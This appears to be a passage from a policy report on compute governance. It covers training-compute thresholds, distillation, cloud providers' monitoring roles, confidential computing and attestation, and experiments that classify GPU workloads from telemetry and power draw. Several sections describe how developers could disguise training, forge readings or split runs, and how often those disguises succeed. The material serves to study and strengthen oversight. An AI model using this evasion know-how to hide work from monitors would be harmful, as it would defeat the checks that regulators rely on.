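Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training, the large initial run. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. They also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training computation would. Together, these figures are a problem for any threshold, because a model pre-trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might perform like one that took between 10^25 and 4 × 10^25, while its official total would hardly change, even under the EU's rule that fine-tuning counts.

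Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training. In September 2025, the research group Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less computation to train than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. Epoch attributed this to the better return OpenAI could get by giving a smaller model more training after the initial run. GPT-5 was the more capable model, so ranking the two by training computation would put the less capable one first.

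This reversal matters little for a filter if both models are above the threshold, but a threshold between them would catch the weaker model and miss the stronger one. Epoch expected the next generation to use more computation again, so the reversal may reflect OpenAI's plans at the time more than the long-term trend.

A threshold based on training computation also leaves out inference, the computation used when people run a model. A reasoning model can produce a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. It then solves harder problems for users who pay for more inference, even though its weights and training total stay the same. Erben and colleagues, whose study Heim also co-wrote, list this among the reasons why the link between pre-training computation and capability has weakened. They add that their advice would probably have been different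 a year earlier, which suggests that a threshold written into law could become outdated.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. The EU's rules don't count the computation that trained the teacher toward the student's total, though they do count the computation used to generate private training data with the teacher.

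Suppose a teacher model took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 200 billion parameters per token. It generates a trillion tokens of private text at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. A student model with 8 billion parameters then trains on those tokens and 4 trillion others, which takes another 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's official total is 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about a sixteenth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer probably doesn't know how many parameters it has and will have to guess the compute used to generate the text, which is the larger part of the total.

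New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The student model in this example would not have been covered, because training it at 40% utilisation takes about 440,000 hours on an H100 chip, or roughly $0.9 million at $2 an hour.

A student model is generally less capable than its teacher across the full range of tasks. But a developer that wants only one skill can choose teacher outputs that demonstrate it, and one skill may be enough to make the student a cyberattack or biological weapons risk.

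### How many models are above each line

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass this threshold within months. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Outsiders can only estimate training compute, because most leading developers no longer publish the parameter and token counts needed to calculate it. This makes any count of models above 10^26 FLOP especially doubtful.

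In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above the 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, far fewer than either forecast.

Whether the EU should raise its threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. To identify the most advanced models, it has to rise, because the computation used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. To identify every model that can do a particular kind of harm, it has to fall as efficiency improves, and it will cover more models from smaller companies over time. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the first purpose, while concern about biological weapons fits the second, since a model that can help someone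 make such a weapon is no less dangerous because other models can too. Society's defences may also improve, which would be a reason to let the threshold rise.

By law, the Commission must update the threshold when necessary. In February 2026 a review was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on a report of an internal note. Bertuzzi found in April that experts and EU governments had urged a change but the Commission had not committed to one. The Act, as amended in July, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

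### Supplements and replacements

A relative threshold would cover, for instance, every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, close to the number that Erben and colleagues have in mind. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether the rule applied to its model, because a rival might finish a larger run first. The regulator would also need reliable figures for the largest run, and the owner of that run may want to keep them secret.

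Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed basing duties on features of the developer, such as its spending on AI research and development. That avoids arguments over which operations count, and it covers risks inside a company before it has a finished model. California and New York use a milder version, a revenue test that applies in addition to the computation threshold. A revenue test can miss a new company that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet. A spending test is better, but a company can divide its spending among affiliates. Either test would miss a small developer that distils a dangerous model cheaply.

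"Effective compute" adjusts the training compute total for better methods. If this year's methods are three times as efficient as those of a reference year, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^25. This would correct for the drift in the table above, but someone would have to measure the efficiency of each developer's methods. Developers guard these methods closely, and their efficiency may differ from one task to another.

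Heim and Koessler also consider the number of users, which shows how far a failure could spread. This number is not known before release, and it is a poor measure of the danger from a model that one hostile group uses in private.

Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring how dangerous it is, and Heim and Koessler would combine them with a compute threshold to make sure the most capable models are caught. Tests can't replace the threshold as a first filter, because they are expensive and someone has to decide which of the thousands of existing models to test.

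## What compute providers can see and verify

Compute thresholds depend on developers' self-reported figures. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that none of the EU, the US or the UK has set up an independent technical check on those figures. When a developer rents chips, the compute provider could do some of the checking because it already keeps records on the customer and the machines.

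### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues describe four roles that providers could play. As a securer, the provider protects model weights, algorithms and data from theft. As a record keeper, it records who used how much computing power, and officials can request these records later, for instance to trace the developer of a model that caused harm. As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether they use the chips as declared. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off a customer's access.

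Record keeping is the easiest task for compute providers, because they already need the records for billing, maintenance and fraud detection. Their security is usually good enough against opportunistic attackers, but Heim and colleagues think it is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. Providers can easily close an account, but blocking a particular model is harder because they would have to see the customer's code or data to recognise it.

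Monitoring depends most on verification. If a customer says it is training five small models instead of one large one, the provider would check whether the machines behave like five separate jobs. Heim and colleagues compare this to tax audits and suggest that spot checks may be enough for most customers, with continuous monitoring for riskier work. They also see a conflict of interest where the provider has close financial ties to the developer, as Microsoft has with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. The provider and the developer both gain from fast progress, so they have a reason to collude on false reports.

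### From customer details to training data

The table below follows the levels of data that Heim and colleagues drew up from providers' privacy policies, other public information and interviews with six large and small providers. The interviews took place between October 2023 and February 2024, so practice may have changed since.

| Data | Who collects it | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
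|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details: name, address, payment, IP addresses | Providers generally | Who is renting, if the details are true | Whether someone else stands behind the customer |
| Billing and hardware requests: chips, hours, network links | Providers generally | The most computation the customer could have done | What the chips did |
| Cluster readings: power draw, traffic between servers | Providers generally, for maintenance | Which servers work together, and often the kind of job | The content of the job |
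| Chip readings: core use, memory traffic, number format | Some providers, with difficulty on bare metal | The amount of computation more exactly, and better evidence of the kind of job | What the model is learning |
| Code and training data | The customer only | The model's design, its data and any tests the customer ran | What the finished model can do, until someone tests it |

Customers can fake many of their personal or company details but would struggle to fake their billing records. They can change the cluster and chip readings by running the job differently, though this usually slows the job down.

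Power draw rises when a chip works harder, but not in proportion to the number of operations, so the provider has to calibrate the readings for each type of chip. Traffic in and out of the cluster can show whether machines elsewhere took part in a training run. The most direct sign of training would be continual changes to the weights in the chips' memory, but Heim and colleagues knew of no way for providers to observe this.

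### Classifying a job

Heim and colleagues outline a process that a provider could use to classify large jobs:

1. The provider lists the hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. Providers tend to specialise, so the list may be short.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each set-up and records the cluster and chip readings. Providers with similar hardware could pool their recordings.
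3. It uses the recordings to write rules that separate one kind of job from another, or to train a machine-learning classifier, and tests the result.
4. When a customer requests or already uses one of these set-ups, the provider verifies its identity and asks what it is running. It then compares the declaration with the automated classification and investigates further where useful, especially if the classifier is unsure.

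Recording known jobs at full scale would be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, one day on 10,000 chips costs $480,000, so providers would probably record smaller jobs and hope that larger ones look similar. The recordings would also go out of date. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs in 2024 to keep the chips steadily busy and exchange little data with the internet, but they warned that these signs change with training methods. Reinforcement learning probably changes them because it involves a large share of inference.

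Research classifiers have reached about 95% accuracy under favourable conditions, but a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. The declaration helps because the classifier only has to support or contradict a specific claim. It could also make enforcement easier, since it is probably simpler to penalise a customer for a false statement than for an ambiguous power reading.

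### Two customers with the same chips

Lindqvist AI, the invented Swedish developer, rents 30,000 H100s for 100 days to train its language model. Suppose Vasara Climate, an invented research company, rents an identical cluster for the same period to simulate the atmosphere. Both orders are on the provider's list, so the provider verifies both companies and asks what they plan to run. The invoices look the same. At peak speed, each cluster could perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, so the provider can't rule out that either company will train a model using more than 10^26 operations.

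The power readings may not help much, because both jobs can keep the chips busy for weeks. Ansari notes that power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and in April 2026 knew of no published study of how often relying on it would cause false alarms. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) has since provided power recordings of 25 kinds of non-AI work on an Nvidia H200. Internet traffic doesn't distinguish the two customers either, because neither has users to serve. The provider can only tell from it that neither cluster looks like a large inference service.

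Traffic between the servers is more useful. Lindqvist's chips pool their gradients at every training step, so large groups of servers exchange data at regular intervals. Vasara's program divides the atmosphere into blocks, and each chip mainly exchanges values with the chips that handle neighbouring blocks.

The number format may be the clearest sign of AI training. Lindqvist trains in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, while most scientific simulations need greater precision. Counters inside the chips can record the formats, but Heim and colleagues say that collecting such detailed readings on an individual customer would be unusual, and that the provider would have to explain the practice in its terms of service.

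Lindqvist could falsely declare that it is running a simulation and try to imitate one, for example by using unusual number formats or leaving the chips partly idle. If this made the job run 20% longer, a $150 million order would cost $30 million more, which might deter a commercial developer but not one backed by a government. If the readings contradict the declaration, the provider can ask for evidence, much as a bank asks about a suspicious transfer.

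Suppose instead that Vasara trains a neural network to forecast the weather. The provider would see a large training run on each cluster and could report both correctly. Only Lindqvist's model might be able to help with a cyberattack, but the provider can learn little from the readings about what a model is for.

### When the customer encrypts its work inside the hardware

Providers have long encrypted customers' files in storage and in transit. But a chip normally has to decrypt data before calculating with it, and someone with enough control over the machine could then read it. Confidential computing prevents this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware designed to stop the machine's operator from seeing what is inside. Nvidia's H100 has one, as do data-centre processors from AMD and Intel.

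If Lindqvist turns this protection on, the provider can't read its code and data, which the provider normally doesn't do anyway under its own policies. The provider also can't obey a government order to hand over the data in readable form, which Heim and colleagues count as an advantage for customers who don't trust foreign governments. It still knows who the customer is, how many chips the customer has and for how long, how much power they draw and how much data passes between servers, but it may lose some of the chip readings. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists monitoring tools that keep the protected area intact among the projects researchers could take on.

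The same hardware can let a customer prove something about its work through remote attestation. This is a signed statement from the hardware about which program it ran, and someone elsewhere can check it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain how such statements could support rules on AI. Suppose that Lindqvist wants to show a regulator that it trained its model without any DNA or protein sequences:

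1. Lindqvist and the regulator agree on a checking program, and both read its code. The program will run Lindqvist's training code, screen the data and output only "yes" or "no".
2. When the machine starts, secure boot checks that it is loading approved system software. The hardware then computes a fingerprint of the checking program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a private key that the machine's operator cannot read. Lindqvist and the regulator compare the fingerprint with that of the program they agreed on.
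4. Lindqvist releases the key to its encrypted training code and data, which only the checking program can use.
5. The program trains the model and screens the data, and the hardware signs the answer.

The regulator learns that the agreed program ran on genuine hardware and gave this answer. It doesn't see Lindqvist's training code or data. A similar program could count the operations in a run, or certify that a customer had run a particular safety test on a particular model.

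The proof is only as reliable as the checking program. If Lindqvist had rewritten protein sequences as ordinary-looking text, a simple filter might have passed them, and Baker and colleagues list disguised data and weights among the unsolved problems. A certificate for one training run also doesn't show that it was the only one, since a customer could leave out or delete unfavorable certificates. Baker and colleagues suggest a form of secure boot that the customer can't switch off, which would make the chips record all their work.

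### What works in 2026

The basic hardware is on the market. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes Nvidia's confidential computing platform as the most mature one aimed at AI and says that organisations can use it to train models in the cloud. It also describes recent work that ties an attestation to evidence that the machine is a specific registered one in a secured data centre. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with the developer Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Developers have released a limited open-source version of the certificates that link a model to its code and data.

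Using this technology to monitor a large training run is much less mature. *AI Security Priorities* found in July 2026 that efforts still focused on inference, and that common formats for attestations and tools to check them still had to be built. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers the technology usable for smaller models but not yet for frontier models, partly because it claims that most implementations still depend on ordinary processors. That claim seems doubtful, since Nvidia's chips already support the technology.

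Security is a more serious obstacle, because a forged certificate could be worse than none. Baker and colleagues, in a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, expect that attackers could break current versions. They cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Imperfect hardware may still be adequate for a cooperative customer that only wants to protect its trade secrets, but it provides much weaker evidence about a customer with the skill and motive to cheat.

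Another proposal is for the chips to count their own operations, so that officials don't have to rely on the customer's figures or the provider's estimates. The H100 already has counters that could do this, but they are meant for debugging, and customers may be able to tamper with them. Ansari concludes that secure metering still needs research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years for the chips to become widespread.

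### Privacy, trade secrets and the US Constitution

Even a provider that never reads a customer's code can learn things the customer wants to keep secret. The traffic between servers can show how a developer divides its model among the chips, and the chip readings show how efficiently the model trains. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models themselves, so a customer may be giving this information to a competitor.

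Foreign customers may also worry that governments could access their data. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US ordered Microsoft, under its foreign intelligence law, to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that China's intelligence law requires Chinese companies to help the state. They answer that monitoring need only cover the few companies that can afford frontier models, and that privacy law protects individuals' data much more strictly than companies' data.

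In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) examines how far the US government could compel providers to look at their customers' work. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A private company's search normally isn't covered, but it can be if the company acts mainly to help the government. In 2020, an appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned files for images of child abuse, because the law required it to report any it found but not to look for them.

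By the same reasoning, Lu thinks the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2024 proposal would have been safe, since it required providers to report the training runs they knew about and did not order them to search. But a provider with no duty to investigate may find very little, while a duty to inspect customers' models or data would make the provider look like the government's agent. Providers have no established business reason for such inspections.

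The protection also depends on what the provider hands over. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers had no protected privacy in the numbers they dialled, because they had given those numbers to the telephone company. Lu expects courts to treat chip-hours and usage logs the same way. Lu thinks encrypted training data is different, because encrypting it resembles locking a container and because recent Supreme Court decisions on mobile phones have given digital data more protection. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption is closer to writing in a foreign language, which creates no right to privacy. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. Courts disagree on whether customers give up their protection by accepting a provider's terms of service.

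Lu doesn't distinguish between American and foreign customers, although the January proposal covered only foreign ones. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico. A foreign developer with few ties to the US might therefore have a weaker Fourth Amendment claim than an American one, though its data could be on American servers.

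Providers themselves could object to reporting requirements under the First Amendment, which protects the freedom not to speak. Courts generally allow the government to require businesses to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to report. The date and size of a training run would probably qualify, but a provider's opinion on whether a model could help with cyberattacks might not. The January proposal came close to requiring such an opinion.

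Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech, because it would contradict the provider's public promises of privacy. This claim is more contested. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, but several commentators think code that merely performs a function is not protected. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 against an order to help unlock an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question.

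### How far content-free data goes

Most of these objections are much weaker if the provider reports only usage figures. Lu recommends limiting reports to objective measures such as these. Heim and colleagues would not require providers to report even these unless they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This limited reporting may be enough for a rule that applies above 10^26 operations, because the provider can ask the few customers who rent that much computing power what they are doing.

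Monitoring compute usage works less well for smaller models with specialised dangers. A hundred H100s at 40% utilisation would reach Executive Order 14110's threshold for biological-sequence models, 10^23 operations, in 29 days and cost about $140,000. Far more customers can afford this than a frontier training run, and the usage figures would look much the same whether the data were protein sequences or customer-service emails. To tell them apart, someone has to examine the data or trust an attestation about it.

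## Experiments that recognise training from telemetry and power draw

A provider that asks a large customer what it is running needs a way to check the answer. Readings from the chips could provide one without exposing the customer's code or data. But when Heim and colleagues proposed such checks in 2024, researchers had mostly built their classifiers assuming that nobody would try to fool them. Two experiments from 2026 tested the idea on recent AI chips, with both ordinary and disguised training. One used telemetry, the routine readings that a chip reports about itself, and the other measured the electric current flowing into a chip.

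An earlier paper, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), released records of 3,430 labelled jobs to help data centres run more efficiently. Its best method used 60 seconds of seven chip readings to identify which of 26 types of neural network a job was running, and was right about 93% of the time. All the labelled jobs were training runs, so the challenge did not test whether methods could distinguish training from inference.

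### Why a weight update leaves a trace

A chip draws different amounts of current during different parts of a training step. The forward and backward passes consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which keeps the arithmetic units busy and draws a lot of current. During the weight update, the chip fetches the weights it holds and their gradients, does a little arithmetic on each and writes the results back. Memory speed limits this work, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time and the current dips. Inference has no weight update, so it lacks this regular dip.

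Energy use is another clue, because the backward pass makes training on a token use roughly three times as much energy as processing it in inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, call this a fundamental constraint, because a developer can't avoid the extra energy without giving up the weight updates. This is true but of limited use, because a provider doesn't know how many tokens a chip has processed, and an inference service that handles three times as many can use as much energy as a training run.

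A single snapshot of the chip's activity isn't enough to identify training either. Rahman and Tajdari measured the ratio of arithmetic to data moved through memory in 286 non-training jobs on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio was in the same range as in training. A language model reading a prompt was an especially close match because it processes many tokens at once, as the forward pass of training does. A classifier therefore has to track how the readings change over time.

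### Telemetry from nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings from each GPU once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, the two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server. Nvidia's GPUs have provided these readings for several generations, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow a job. A profiling tool that gives far more detail can make a job take 13 to 54 times as long, which customers wouldn't accept.

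The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip:

| Kind of job | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers; language models with up to 70 billion parameters |
| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | Language models with up to 671 billion parameters; speech recognition; image generation |
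| Other work | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video processing, idle chips |

The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They used these features to build a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the chip is training.

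The forest correctly labelled 98.2% of windows from runs it had not learned from. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other windows as training (its false-positive rate). Accuracy was almost the same with windows of only five seconds.

The paper presents these figures as results for undisguised work, but they are based on 1,396 runs, which must include most of the disguised ones. The classifier had also usually been trained on other runs of the same programs. In a stricter test using only ordinary jobs, the researchers left one program at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on it. Average accuracy was 97.6%, so the classifier had learned more than patterns specific to particular programs.

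The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. For each of nine GPU models, the researchers built the classifier from data on the other eight and tested it on the one left out. With undisguised jobs, it made no errors on eight of the models and was more than 99% accurate on the B200. A classifier built from a single GPU model transferred less well. Accuracy stayed above 90% when it was built from one data-centre chip and tested on another, but often fell below 50% when it was built from a consumer chip. Providers would therefore benefit from pooling recordings from several kinds of data-centre hardware, as Heim and colleagues suggested.

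### From accuracy to false alarms

A false-positive rate of 3% can still produce many false alarms if few jobs are training. Suppose a provider screens 10,000 jobs, of which 200 are training. With the recall and false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, it would get

200 × 0.989 ≈ 198 true alarms

9,800 × 0.0306 ≈ 300 false alarms

The detector would miss only two training jobs, but 60% of its 498 alarms would be false. In the experiment, 97% of alarms were correct, largely because 62% of the runs were training.

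This example applies the rates to whole jobs, although the researchers measured them on 30-second windows. An hour contains 120 such windows. If errors occurred at random, a provider that raised an alarm after one suspicious window would flag about 98% of innocent hour-long jobs, while a provider that waited until most windows looked suspicious would flag almost none.

Real errors are unlikely to be random, because some kinds of inference resemble training more than others. A customer running one of them might trigger false alarms all day. Without error rates for whole jobs, the figure of 300 is only a rough guide.

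The provider could require a higher probability before it acts, but it would then miss more training. Screening by size first would probably help more. If only 100 of the 10,000 jobs use enough computing power to matter, and 60 of these are training, the same rates would give about 59 true alarms and one false alarm. A provider can investigate 60 customers individually, and it may already have a declaration from each to compare with the readings.

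### Current measured outside the chip

In the other main experiment, reported in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 instead of using the chip's own readings. The probe is a coil that senses the magnetic field around the cables, so it needs no software on the machine. It took about ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

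The researchers made 930 ordinary recordings. Of these, 680 covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded ten times during inference and ten times during each of three common forms of training. The other 250 covered 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy when tested on language models excluded from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

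Most of the useful information was in fluctuations slower than 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95% after the researchers cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256. Cheaper equipment might therefore be good enough. The probe can't detect a steady current, though, so it can't measure the total energy a job uses. The classifier relies on the shape of the fluctuations, and the weight update stood out more than any other part of training.

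Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but recordings of a large run would not always contain one. A run that takes a million steps in 100 days completes one every 8.6 seconds, so many five-second recordings would miss the update, a problem that longer recordings would solve.

A more serious limitation is that all the inference recordings showed models reading prompts, rather than generating text one token at a time, which is much of what a chatbot does.

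In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and tested them on new recordings from an H200. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake in only 2.4% of windows but completely missed one hidden training run. Kimpson's recording equipment and features were somewhat different, so the test was not an exact replication. The results still suggest that the 97% accuracy could fall considerably when customers run programs unlike those in the original recordings.

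### Detection of disguised training

Both research teams also tried to disguise training as something else. The fairest way to test a classifier is with a kind of disguise it was not trained on, because a customer who wants to hide training could invent a new one.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of disguise | 20 | 4 |
| Disguised runs or recordings | 421 | 680 |
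| Detection of unfamiliar disguises | 92.2% on average | At least 99% for three of the four |
| Detection of the hardest kind | 42.6% | 48% to 88% |

Rahman and Tajdari's average rises to 95.2% without the two kinds of disguise whose designers knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. One of those two was the hardest to detect, which is a good reason for a provider to keep the details of its classifier secret. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A version trained only on ordinary jobs did much worse and missed one kind of disguise entirely.

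An average over 20 disguises is of limited use, because someone hiding a training run will look for the disguise that works best. Detection fell below 90% for five of the 20. Rahman and Tajdari still think that the defender has the advantage, mainly because their classifier recognised at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several GPUs. They attribute this to the traffic between the chips. None of their nine readings measures the fast links that carry most of this traffic, so the classifier must have detected the traffic indirectly, through its effects.

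Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest case to at least 98% by adding a rule that checks for the brief dip from a weight update. They chose the rule's settings so that it would add no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, so those recordings can't be used to estimate how often it would wrongly flag new customers.

Disguises also slow training. In the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown, disguised training was between 28% and 69% slower than ordinary full training of the same model. At those rates, a developer with a $150 million order would spend roughly $59 million to $339 million more to finish the same work. The extra cost would be far lower for a much smaller model. The slowdown figures come from a single chip, so the cost on a large cluster could be quite different.

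### Readings that the operator could forge

Improving the classifier doesn't prevent errors caused by false readings. Whoever controls the software that reports a chip's telemetry could invent readings or replay old ones. When a provider manages the machine and the customer controls only its own programs, the provider can collect the readings itself. It has much less reason to trust readings from a bare metal server. A regulator has the same problem with a developer that owns its data centre, or with a provider that might help a customer hide its work.

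Rahman and Tajdari say that their results hold against an untrusted operator only if the hardware supplies tamper-resistant telemetry. This requires:

- a protected route for reading the counters, which the operator's software can't alter;
- a signature on each set of readings from a key inside the hardware, with a fresh random number to stop anyone from reusing old readings;
- secure boot for the monitoring program, so that nobody can replace it with one that never raises an alarm.

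Much of this resembles the remote attestation Baker and colleagues proposed for checking training data, but here the hardware attests to its own readings.

An external current probe avoids this problem because its signal never passes through the operator's software. The operator can change the signal only by changing the work the chip physically does. The probe should also function when customers encrypt their work inside the hardware.

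To use a probe, the inspector needs physical access, protection against tampering and perhaps a permanent presence in the data centre. Very detailed measurements can also reveal too much. Researchers have recovered the structure of neural networks from the magnetic fields around a chip's power cables. A developer that accepts counters sampled once a second might reasonably object to a probe that takes millions of readings.

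A simpler precaution is to compare the chip's reported power with a meter on the building's supply. Rahman and Tajdari did this on one desktop computer with a smart plug, and during ordinary jobs the two readings rose and fell by nearly the same number of watts. In a data centre, a large gap between the readings could expose crudely faked power reports, although cooling and other equipment would make the comparison less exact.

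### Testing a machine that nobody trusts

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that both the server and its GPU may give false information. They point out that even the H100 has no built-in usage log that its operator can't alter. They therefore send the GPU a task and time its response, because a GPU that is busy with other work will respond late.

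Their most practical test concerns memory:

1. The verifier fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory with random data, which the operator can't compress.
2. At an unpredictable moment within the next two minutes, it sends the chip a fresh random number.
3. The chip has to combine this number with the stored data and return a short fingerprint.
4. The verifier checks both the answer and the time it took.

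If the operator has moved the data out of the chip's memory to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection, which added more than a third of a second in the experiment. A language model with 72 billion parameters pushed part of the data out of memory and caused a visible delay.

The researchers also tried continuous puzzles that occupy the chip's arithmetic units. These increased power use and slowed the language model running alongside, while the memory test had little effect on power use or speed.

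These tests can show that a chip is busy or short of memory, but not why. Monfared and colleagues ran them alongside inference but did not test whether training produces a different delay or measure how often the tests would give a wrong result. A customer renting H100s would be unlikely to agree to give up three-quarters of the chips' memory, so the method seems better suited to confirming that supposedly idle chips are idle.

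### Checking declared work

Heim and colleagues' approach starts with the customer's declaration, which a classifier can check without examples of training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 and built a classifier using only permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle). It raises an alarm when the current differs too much from all of these.

The method flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, including those disguised in one of five ways. On a separate test day it detected all 188 hidden training episodes that Kimpson scored, usually within about three seconds. The tests did not include the kind of disguise that had reduced detection most in the two earlier experiments, so these figures don't show that the method is harder to fool.

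There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, Lindqvist AI's 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour unless the provider combined the readings from many chips. The test chip generated text for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. There were no false alarms while it generated text, but half an hour is too short to rule out a rate of several an hour.

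An alarm means only that the chip may be doing something the customer did not declare. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm almost continuously, so an alarm alone could not support an accusation of secret training, though it does justify asking the customer for an explanation.

The method also depends on good reference recordings. In a rough check, the monitor flagged 29% of text generation when it used a short reference from a different day. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. These failures are obvious, but with other errors in the reference, the monitor missed training and raised no alarms.

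Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings, spread them over several sessions and regularly run known training workloads to check that the monitor still reacts to them. This would be easier for a company that runs one service for months than for a research customer that changes its programs every week.

### From one server to a frontier training run

None of these experiments used a cluster as large as those that monitoring rules are meant to cover. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server, and their runs lasted less than three minutes on average. The two current-probe experiments each used a single GPU. A frontier training run can last months on tens of thousands of chips, with pauses for failures, tests and saving the weights.

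Large training runs could be easier to recognise, because thousands of chips repeating the same cycle together give the provider many measurements of the same job. But if the classifier misclassifies the job, it could repeat the same error across thousands of chips. A provider could test whether size helps by recording a few large runs whose purpose it already knows.

Reinforcement learning is a more immediate gap, since neither main experiment lists it among its ordinary training jobs. These runs involve so much inference that individual windows may contain no training, and the provider might need hours of readings to classify the job. Rahman and Tajdari also tested only Nvidia chips, while Google and Amazon rent out processors they designed themselves.

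Recognising training doesn't reveal how much computation the customer performed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on the possible total.

A classifier could still lower the upper limit that a provider calculates from its invoices. For Lindqvist's 100-day order, that limit is 2.6 × 10^26 operations, assuming 16-bit arithmetic. If reliable readings showed that the chips had spent only 30 of the 100 days training, they could have used at most 7.8 × 10^25 operations for it, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. If a customer split a run between providers, each could calculate this only for its own share.

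The experiments also do not measure how dangerous a model is. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives the same label to an image classifier and a 70-billion-parameter language model, so the provider would still need the customer's declaration, or tests of the finished model, to know whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

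## Recognising one training run divided among accounts, providers or sites

A developer could divide a training run among several accounts, providers or data centres. Researchers call this compute structuring, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists it among the difficulties that methods for classifying computing jobs still have to overcome. It resembles structuring in banking. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so someone with $27,000 might make three deposits of $9,000 to avoid the report. Banks therefore have to add up the cash transactions that they know one person made on the same day, and structuring is itself a crime.

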